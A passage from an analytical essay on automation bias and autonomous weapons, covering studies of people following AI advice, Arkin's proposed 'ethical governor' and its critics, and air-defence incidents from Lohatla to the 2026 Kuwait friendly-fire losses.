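"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because it requires knowing in advance whether the person or the machine will do better, and in a war the answer can change with the mix of tracks. These averages also pool many kinds of task, and a commander can learn little from them about which errors the team makes. An officer who changes several correct answers to wrong ones may still be worth having if one of the errors the officer corrects would have been an attack on an airliner.

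Still, the pattern suggests that if the computer is much better than people at recognising ballistic missiles, an officer who second-guesses that label will probably do harm. For an aircraft near an airfield, the machine's label is more useful as advice, because an experienced officer may have knowledge the software lacks.

### Who follows the machine's advice

Few of those studies had anything to do with war. One that did, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participants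 could change their answer.

How often people switched after advice from the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate a 20% chance of switching for people with the least background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate it. In their account, complete novices are wary, beginners are overconfident, and people who know more are aware of what can go wrong.

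The data support the hump better than this explanation of it. Switching measures reliance, and it includes people who were right to take good advice. In the practice rounds the average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. There were also very few people at the expert end, as only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

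Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. This time the researchers separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

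The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Taking account of testing is a good habit for an officer, but it couldn't improve anyone's score in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues point to West Point's training, including its lessons on AI. But the cadets also scored much higher in practice (77% correct, against 52% for the civilians), all attended an American academy, and took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow bad advice. Some other feature of the cadets could account for the gap, such as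 traits common among people who go to West Point.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of machines. That figure looks far too high, because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial, even those in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials, and the analysis uses 516. The researchers also accept that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it.

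The West Point experiment did not test any remedy, since everyone saw the same screens. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only after they had received advice. Skitka's training had no effect on errors of omission.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

In war, the armed service sets the rules for using a machine, as the experimenter does in a laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how two services used similar technology. It describes the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. It argues that training, doctrine and certification can build automation bias into an organisation, regardless of individual operators'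 habits.

The histories of Patriot and Aegis fit this description. The Army taught small Patriot crews to trust the automatic mode, while the Navy reserved Aegis's automatic mode for cruise missiles and otherwise left the decision to a captain and a full team. The typical failures differed accordingly. A Patriot crew accepted a wrong label in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes had the right data but did not use it.

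Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" but the crew rejected the identification. This overstates what the computer did, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew's error was mainly a failure to read the numbers it displayed.

The Army partly tried to copy the Navy by modelling its Fire Coordination Center on an Aegis ship, but the record is too thin to show that the Navy's way is safer. Each service had only a few such accidents, and nobody has published how many tracks its crews judged correctly. The jobs also differ, because ballistic missiles leave a Patriot crew little time to confer, and an Army battery has far fewer people than a cruiser.

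In tests of tactical decision-making under pressure, experienced naval teams too periodically lost their grasp of the situation, fixed on a single task and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They also mixed up track numbers, for example by recalling 7033 as 7003. Someone aboard the Vincennes may have made the same kind of mistake. To find out which service's practice is safer, researchers would have to test crews trained in each way on the same tracks.

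## The argument that machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers

Experiments on supervision measure whether people or machines classify more accurately. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose laboratory at Georgia Tech did research on armed robots with US Army funding, asks which would break the law of war less often. The most relevant rules of that law are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

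Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that robots could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. His case has five premises:

1. Soldiers break the law of war and cover up for each other.
2. Robots need not have the fears, anger and biases that lead soldiers to do so.
3. Robots will have better sensors and will combine information faster.
4. Engineers can build the law into a robot as limits on when it fires.
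5. A robot that does better than soldiers is good enough to use, even if it still makes mistakes.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin argues that robots could be made to fight more lawfully than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He does not claim that anyone has built such a robot, but he thinks that if one were built, there might be a moral duty to use it.

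### What soldiers admitted in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV* (2006), a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. In August to October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq answered it anonymously. Arkin and the advocacy group Human Rights First give these results:

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
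| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
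| I have faced ethical situations in which I did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. The rate was nearly twice as high among troops with high levels of anger.

The survey does not represent American troops in general. According to HuffPost, officials told reporters that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat. The figure of 55% for reporting a killing is also in some doubt. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts it at 44% of soldiers, or 581 of the 1,320. The two figures could both be right if about a fifth of the soldiers skipped the question, since 581 is 55% of 1,056.

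A bigger problem for Arkin is that the answers contain little about shooting. Soldiers admitted to insults, damage and kicks, which an armed drone could hardly commit. Comparing soldiers with robots would require knowing how often soldiers fire at the wrong people. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, cite research that attributes nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war to misidentification. (The figure presumably covers only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since insurgents' bombs killed many civilians.) They also report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. That 77% is a share of losses, not an error rate, and it is high partly because Iraq destroyed only eight.

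Arkin thinks it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war in combat, even with training. Warner and colleagues have evidence against this. In the winter of 2007–2008, officers in Iraq led their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

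There was no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who have just heard the right answers may repeat them on a form. Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so calmer months could also have produced part of the improvement. Still, a cheap training programme may have removed much of the misconduct that Arkin proposes to remove with robots, so the human record he wants robots to beat could itself improve.

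Arkin also cites a wartime Army study in which only 15% of the American infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned how its author got that number. If the number is even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to kill has saved lives, though it has also lost battles, and a robot would not have that reluctance.

### What a robot would not feel

A robot need not protect itself, so a commander can risk losing it by sending it closer for a second look, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Engineers can also build it without anger or the desire for revenge. Arkin adds that a robot need not fall into scenario fulfilment, which he partly blames for the Vincennes shootdown. It could combine data from through-wall radar, acoustic and seismic sensors, and intelligence reports faster than any person. A robot working beside soldiers might also record and report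 their crimes, which would help with the silence that the survey found.

The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller add that noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing two tasks at once make soldiers worse at identifying targets. They also cite experiments in which people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

But a remotely piloted drone is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and its pilot, thousands of kilometres away, has no reason to fear for his life. The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, points out that drone operators often watch a target for hours and get to know the people on the ground far better than an artillery officer does. Arkin worries that distance numbs them. Either way, the absence of fear is an argument for unmanned weapons in general, and the case for autonomy has to rest on reducing bias, reacting faster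 or working when the enemy jams the radio link.

Whether a robot holds fire or puts its own survival first also depends on who writes its software. Howard accepts that another army could make "fire" the default, and an army with few robots might well program them to protect themselves. Machines can have mistaken expectations too. The Patriot's stored description of an anti-radiation missile was in effect an expectation, and in 2003 a British Tornado matched it.

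### The ethical governor

For the fourth premise, Arkin proposes software he calls an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the program commands an attack, the governor checks the command in four steps.

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it does not fire.
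2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the one on attacking hospitals? If so, it does not fire.
3. Do the orders for this mission require an attack on this kind of target? If not, it does not fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that keeps the expected harm to civilians within the limit? If not, it does not fire.

The limit in the last step depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the governor allows no harm to civilians, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. The governor stores prohibitions from the law of war in permanent memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. It stores those from a mission's rules of engagement in temporary memory.

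Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation of an armed drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control program ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was driving between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a point where a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The programmer had made a moral choice by having the program try the most effective weapon first and move to a weaker one only if the harm exceeded the limit. The program therefore never checked whether a missile with a much smaller blast would have spared the taxi.

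The demonstration shows that software can apply a rule to facts it already has. The simulator supplied the drone with the facts that the soldiers were enemies and the place was a cemetery, and the researchers made up the figures for weapons and acceptable harm. They acknowledged assuming that robots would one day identify targets accurately, which their critics dispute. Arkin called the work "baby-steps". He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand such a project to the Defense Department get little or no feedback.

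Howard thinks a drone of this kind would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. He may be right, but only if somebody had loaded the hospital's coordinates or the drone had recognised the emblem on the building. Armies sometimes fail to load such data. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado, for example, lacked one set of IFF codes.

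The best-known objections attack different premises, and only some of them depend on how well the machine performs.

| Premise | Objection | Could a better machine answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots will know more about their targets | Recognising a civilian takes an understanding of context | Yes, in principle |
| Engineers can build in the law | Nobody can reduce proportionality to rules | In part |
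| Doing better than soldiers is enough | Armies owe innocent people more than a better average | No |
| Doing better than soldiers is enough | Killing people by machine is disrespectful | No |
| Doing better than soldiers is enough | Nobody may be responsible for an unlawful killing | No |

### Objections that a better machine could answer

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots could not meet the law's requirement to distinguish combatants from civilians and from soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered. Trabucco and Heller quote his three reasons. Robots' sensors could recognise a human but "could not tell us much else", the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and battlefield common sense may not be computable.

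Sharkey's point about sensors is much weaker now, because image recognition has improved enormously since 2012, but his other two points remain stronger. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, notes that men in many countries carry guns as a matter of honour, and that an old tank may be standing in a playground. A robot that recognises every rifle and tank would still get these cases wrong. Sparrow, also a philosopher, doubted that any computer short of human-level intelligence could judge them. He wrote before language models could discuss such questions fluently, but that fluency does not show that they could judge context correctly through a drone's camera.

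Trabucco and Heller reply that critics compare robots with an ideal soldier. They want researchers to list the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measure how well soldiers and machines do them, and estimate how far each could improve. They try this on two cases. In the first, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is standing where enemy forces operate. The attacker has to recognise it as a vehicle, then as a truck, then as civilian, and then work out that it isn't carrying ammunition. Anyone who gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 81% of the time:

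0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

In the second case, which really happened, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the group for men, because the women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, aged between six and seventeen.

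A machine that recognised sickles would have spared the people carrying them, and it would not have been tired or afraid. As evidence that machines are approaching this ability, Trabucco and Heller cite a security system that identifies the weapons of people passing through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. But where few people are armed, most of those flagged by a scanner with 95% accuracy would be unarmed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people in a valley are armed, and that the scanner is right about 95% of the armed and 95% of the unarmed. It will flag 9 or 10 armed people and about 50 unarmed people, so only about 16% of those it flags are armed. Farm tools in a field are also harder to recognise than weapons carried through a doorway.

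Proponents also say that a machine would not mistake farmers for fighters just because it expected to find the enemy. But earlier attacks in the area are evidence that fighters may be present, and a well-designed classifier would use that evidence. The soldiers gave the earlier attacks too much weight, and a programmer could make the same mistake.

A more promising reply is to restrict where robots fight. Sparrow accepts that submarines, combat aircraft and artillery are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, and that machines might even do this better than people. In such settings, he thinks the claim that autonomous weapons can never discriminate "simply looks false". Howard makes the same point about the British Brimstone missile, which only needs to tell tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need far finer judgement. Trabucco and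 Heller go too far when they claim that a machine limited to unquestionably lawful targets would almost certainly not break the rule of distinction. Such a machine can still mistake something else for a lawful target, as the Patriot did with the Tornado.

Arkin's restrictions on robots also weaken his case. Arkin (2015) would use them only beside soldiers, on narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and in wars between states rather than against insurgents. But the survey he uses to show soldiers behaving badly comes from a war against insurgents, where he would not use robots. Soldiers, like robots, also have fewer chances to harm civilians where few are present.

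Wounded soldiers are a problem for machines even in a restricted area. Trabucco and Heller think a machine could easily learn to recognise a white flag or raised hands. Sparrow gives the harder example of an unconscious soldier, who cannot signal surrender and may look just like a soldier lying in ambush.

These disagreements are about facts, so tests could settle many of them. Howard proposes building on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. He wants governments to agree on what each kind of weapon must be able to recognise, and to show in realistic trials that it can. The trials would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attack in 1 of 1,000 decisions, a robot would have to make about 3,000 decisions without a wrongful attack before testers could be 95% confident that it was no worse. A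 simulator could test that many decisions quickly, but only in situations that someone had thought to include.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch objected that proportionality requires case-by-case human judgement, and that nobody can program a robot in advance for every situation it may meet. Sparrow writes that an attacker has to consider, among other things, how important the target is, whether other weapons or ways of achieving the same objective are available, and what would happen if the attack were delayed.

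This objection combines two problems. The first is predicting how many civilians an attack will harm, which better machines could solve. The second is deciding how many are too many. For this, the governor looks up a rating of the target's importance from 1 to 5, but somebody has to supply that rating, and choosing it involves most of the moral judgement.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in the journal International Security, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect better machine prediction to make human judgement more important in war. They describe artificial intelligence as cheap prediction, meaning the use of data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgement about what to aim for and what each outcome is worth. When one of two things used together gets cheaper, the other becomes more valuable, as cheap cars raise the value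 of roads. Goldfarb and Lindsay favour automation where data are good and aims are clear, and dividing the work between people and machines where data are good but aims are hard to settle.

Their claim needs a qualification, because judgement about how to weigh false alarms against misses matters less as prediction improves. A crew that is 60% sure an aircraft is hostile has to consider how bad each mistake would be, but a crew that is 99.99% sure hardly needs to. Better prediction does not reduce the need for judgement about aims. A perfect sensor could show that a strike would kill one enemy commander and three children, but that information would not settle whether to strike. The sensor would also find more targets, so people would face that question more often. They might not answer it carefully, since people in experiments readily follow a machine's advice.

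Arkin suggests letting an operator oversee the robot's reasoning, and others would have the robot ask for help with hard cases. Sparrow answers that waiting for a person sacrifices much of the speed and independence that make such robots useful. He adds that recognising a hard moral case takes the same judgement as resolving it. This somewhat overstates the problem, since software can flag a low-confidence identification without understanding ethics. But it can only flag the kinds of doubt its designers foresaw. In 1983, for example, the Soviet warning system gave its highest reliability rating to a false report of a missile attack.

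Howard's answer is to supplement the rules with neural networks that learn moral habits from examples, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a robot could neither justify its choices nor behave predictably. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and make up their justifications afterwards. That is fair, but an army can at least question a soldier, and a soldier's bad habits do not spread to every other soldier the way a robot's could spread to other robots through a software update.

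### Objections that performance cannot settle

Sparrow doubts that killing fewer civilians than soldiers would is enough to justify using a robot. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Armies can reasonably demand that soldiers fully comply with the rules, even if they rarely do. On this view, sending in a machine that will predictably break the rules is acceptable only to someone who considers nothing but the number of deaths.

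Trabucco and Heller think it would hardly be ethical to prefer more deaths to fewer just because humans did the killing. Their argument is strong when a commander has to choose between two imperfect means, because the law already requires attackers to choose the means that will do civilians the least harm, as far as that is feasible. Sparrow's argument is stronger earlier, when governments decide what to build. The average soldier is then a low standard, and a well-trained soldier with the same sensors may be a better comparison. Arkin also mentions software that would advise soldiers instead of replacing them.

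Another objection would apply even to a robot that never hit a civilian. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that only a human may decide to take a life, much as only a human judge may sentence someone to death. Sparrow makes a similar argument, drawing on Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, and that an attack has to be something one person does to another. On this view, if a robot picks the victim, nobody has considered whether that person should die.

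Sparrow openly admits the weakness of the argument from respect. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and he may know at least as much about his victims as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. He argues that societies decide what counts as respect, as they do for the treatment of corpses, and that most people feel killing someone by robot is treating them like vermin. Trabucco and Heller, who oppose a ban, cite a poll across 26 countries in which more than 60% were against such weapons. Sparrow considers this public feeling enough to justify working for a treaty, but an objection that rests on it will weaken if the public gets used to the weapons. The objection also does not apply to a Phalanx that shoots down a missile, because the missile carries no people.

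The last dispute is about responsibility. Sparrow argues that when a complex machine picks its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the commander for a choice he could not foresee, which would leave nobody to blame. He concedes that this may apply only to machines with more independence than those now planned. Arkin replies that robots are not moral agents, so responsibility stays with people, as it does with any other weapon. His governor does not evaluate an attack until a person has accepted responsibility.

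Better performance would make wrongful deaths rarer but would not settle who is responsible for those that still occur. Human control has not reliably settled this either. A captain turned the key on the Vincennes and a crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and official inquiries cleared them all. A state could assign responsibility by law, for example by making whoever activates an autonomous weapon answerable for everything it attacks. That would be harsh on officers whose weapons behaved unexpectedly, but it would give officers a strong reason not to activate a weapon they did not understand.

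## Air defence errors and successes, 2007–2026

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired into the soldiers on its own firing line, killing nine and wounding 15. The official explanation is that a mechanical part broke, although the accident became a common example of a robot killing its operators.

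### The gun at Lohatla

The first newspaper reports suggested that the computer was at fault. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that fired hundreds of explosive shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the army was looking into a software glitch, although the army's spokesman assumed that the problem was mechanical.

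Four days after the accident, Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament a very different account. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), he said technicians had just finished repairing the gun, one of eight in a line 20 metres apart, and the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second. Guns of this type fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so a burst that short would be two or three shells, whereas emptying both 250-round magazines would take nearly half a minute. Two or three shells seem very few for 24 casualties, so the minister's figure may not be right either.

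A board of inquiry reported in January 2008. The reporter Neo Semono writes that the link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, and that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. The lever's full name, "hand-motor actuator selector", suggests that it switched the gun between hand and motor drive. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht 2008) reports that the police also found a mechanical error and ruled out software and negligence.

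If that is correct, no computer misclassified anything and nobody decided to fire on the soldiers. Outsiders can't check the finding because the government did not publish the full report. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* says the findings were so sensitive that the chief of the Defence Force would tell even a later defence minister about them only if she asked. The army had an obvious interest in a finding that a pin was at fault, but the police reached the same conclusion, and the case for a software fault never went beyond early suspicion.

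### Flight 752 and a radar that pointed the wrong way

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a counter-attack, but it did not close its airspace. A few hours later Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

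The weapon was a Tor, a Russian-built vehicle with its own radar and missiles. Its computer detects and tracks aircraft, and an operator decides whether to fire. Iran's civil aviation authority concluded in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning it with north, so every bearing on the display was wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

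An alignment error rotates the whole picture around the launcher. It leaves an object's distance, height and speed correct, but shifts its position by 2r sin(θ/2), where r is the distance and θ the error. An aircraft 10 km away therefore appeared about 16 km from where it really was:

2 × 10 × sin(52.5°) ≈ 15.9 km

Nothing on the display looks out of place, because everything on it is rotated by the same angle. The crew could have noticed the error only by comparing the display with something outside it, such as the known direction of the airport.

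The operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile, although his display should have shown the correct height and speed of an airliner in an ordinary climb, much as the consoles on the Vincennes had. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The timeline in the official report gives him longer, but still less than a minute. He tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. According to the report, his orders in that case were not to fire.

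The crew made both errors. They gave the Tor a wrong reference, which caused it to show a wrong bearing, and then they fired without permission. An interlock that blocked every launch until the crew had confirmed the alignment might have saved the aircraft without requiring any judgement from the computer.

This explanation comes from the state that fired the missiles. In 2021 a Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it had no access to the launcher or its crew. It blamed senior Iranian officials as well as the operator, partly because the officials had let civilian aircraft keep flying through an area where they expected an attack.

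### The Gettysburg fires on its own carrier's jets

The US Navy published far more about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the same Aegis combat system as the Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024, the ship fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times (2025), the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

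Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of those missiles. Aegis tracked the jet, but the captain made the decision to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times report that many of the usual ways to recognise a friendly aircraft had failed.

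| Source of identification | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Had failed on and off; the sailors on watch did not know it was not working |
| Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the firing, to let a helicopter land |
| Radar plane overhead | Had problems with its own radar |
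| Knowledge of the flight schedule | Crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed |

The sailors could have allowed for an IFF fault if they had known about it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten friendly jets are in the air for every enemy missile and that 2% of friendly jets fail to answer a working IFF query. Silence then raises the chance that a track is a missile from 9% to 83%. If the IFF is broken and no aircraft's answer gets through, silence is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 9%. A crew that does not know about the fault will act on the 83%. The belief that every friendly jet had landed made this worse because it ruled out a friendly jet as the explanation for the silence.

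Software was partly at fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and another said that since the shootdown the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The Navy nevertheless put most of the blame on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong) on the cruiser. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it and had no part in planning that day's strikes. A member of the group's staff told investigators he would have liked more than two days of sailing together, with a chance to fix what did not work. When commanders reassigned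 strike jets to defend the ships, the captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

Fatigue is a plausible cause of the shootdown, though the Navy's summary does not list it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes ships that had been fighting off drones and missiles for several hours, and the shootdown happened in the middle of the night. The summary mentions the high tempo of operations as a factor in a different accident, in which an arresting wire on the carrier failed.

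Once the missiles were in the air, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second jet escaped because the missile missed, not because anyone intervened, although the ability to intervene is supposed to be the advantage of keeping people in charge.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. TWZ also quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose has "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, of command the following month. The verdict on Hodges was much harsher than the one on Captain Rogers, whom the Navy cleared in 1988, even though Hodges had much worse data. The Vincennes' computers had held the correct data throughout.

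Some of that harshness may be due to hindsight, but the group did have some evidence that the tracks were friendly. As the engagement began, the strike group's lawyer noticed that what the crew had labelled a missile had blue symbols, the colour for friendly forces. The inquiry also placed blame higher in the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group.

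### A miss and a fratricide in Kuwait

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within three days air defences in Kuwait had failed in both possible ways. On the morning of 1 March an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. An Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m., but a loudspeaker announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike.

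About 21 hours after the drone hit, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed only that it was not enemy fire (Al-Monitor, 2026).

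The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down the three American F-15Es. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, reports that a single fighter may have launched three missiles, and notes that officials had never specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. This account is compatible with the earlier one that blamed "air defences", since a country's air defences include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground.

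There is still no official public finding on who fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites nothing later than Central Command's original report of friendly fire. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), experts who studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but the reasons for the misidentification remain partly unexplained.

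The drone strike may have been one of those reasons, because a miss that kills people can make others nearby quicker to fire. A source quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* presents the losses as a warning about AI systems. But if the press reports are right, a human pilot fired on three friendly jets, one missile at a time, and those reports do not mention a computer choosing the targets. An article in Defense Daily blames coalition forces for fighting one battle from several unconnected air pictures. That explanation is more convincing because it applies whether the missiles came from a fighter or from the ground.

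People can make the same kind of mistake without a computer. On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers protecting Ukrainian pilots at the Borris firing range shot at what they took for a drone flying at 150 to 200 metres. An airliner had passed over at 2,800 metres. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the news agency AFP, reports that the army first said the soldiers fired ten minutes after the airliner passed. Witnesses disagreed, the defence minister asked for a new report, and the army then accepted that the two events might have overlapped.

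It has not said that the soldiers fired at the airliner. But the confusion would be understandable, because people judge an unfamiliar object by the angle it fills. A 35-metre airliner at 2,800 metres fills the same angle as a 2.2-metre drone at 175 metres. A basic radar would have distinguished them immediately.

### What the interception figures count

Air defences have also stopped many real attacks. A chart in the investigation shows that the Houthis tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident. They did not hit a warship. If the attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for false alarms puts the chance of a hit per attempt below about 1.5%. Some of those missiles and drones would have missed anyway, but the Houthis hit many merchant ships and sank several, which suggests that the warships' defences made a large difference.

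During one of these interceptions, in January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The Navy had bought the Phalanx for this kind of attack, but the USS Stark's gun had not fired during one.

Governments give high success rates for larger attacks, but other evidence often complicates them.

| Attack | Official account | Other evidence |
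|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | Israel: 99% of over 300 drones and missiles stopped | American officials said about half of the ballistic missiles failed by themselves and at least nine hit air bases |
| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | Israel: most of about 180 ballistic missiles stopped | Satellite images showed over 30 impacts at one air base |
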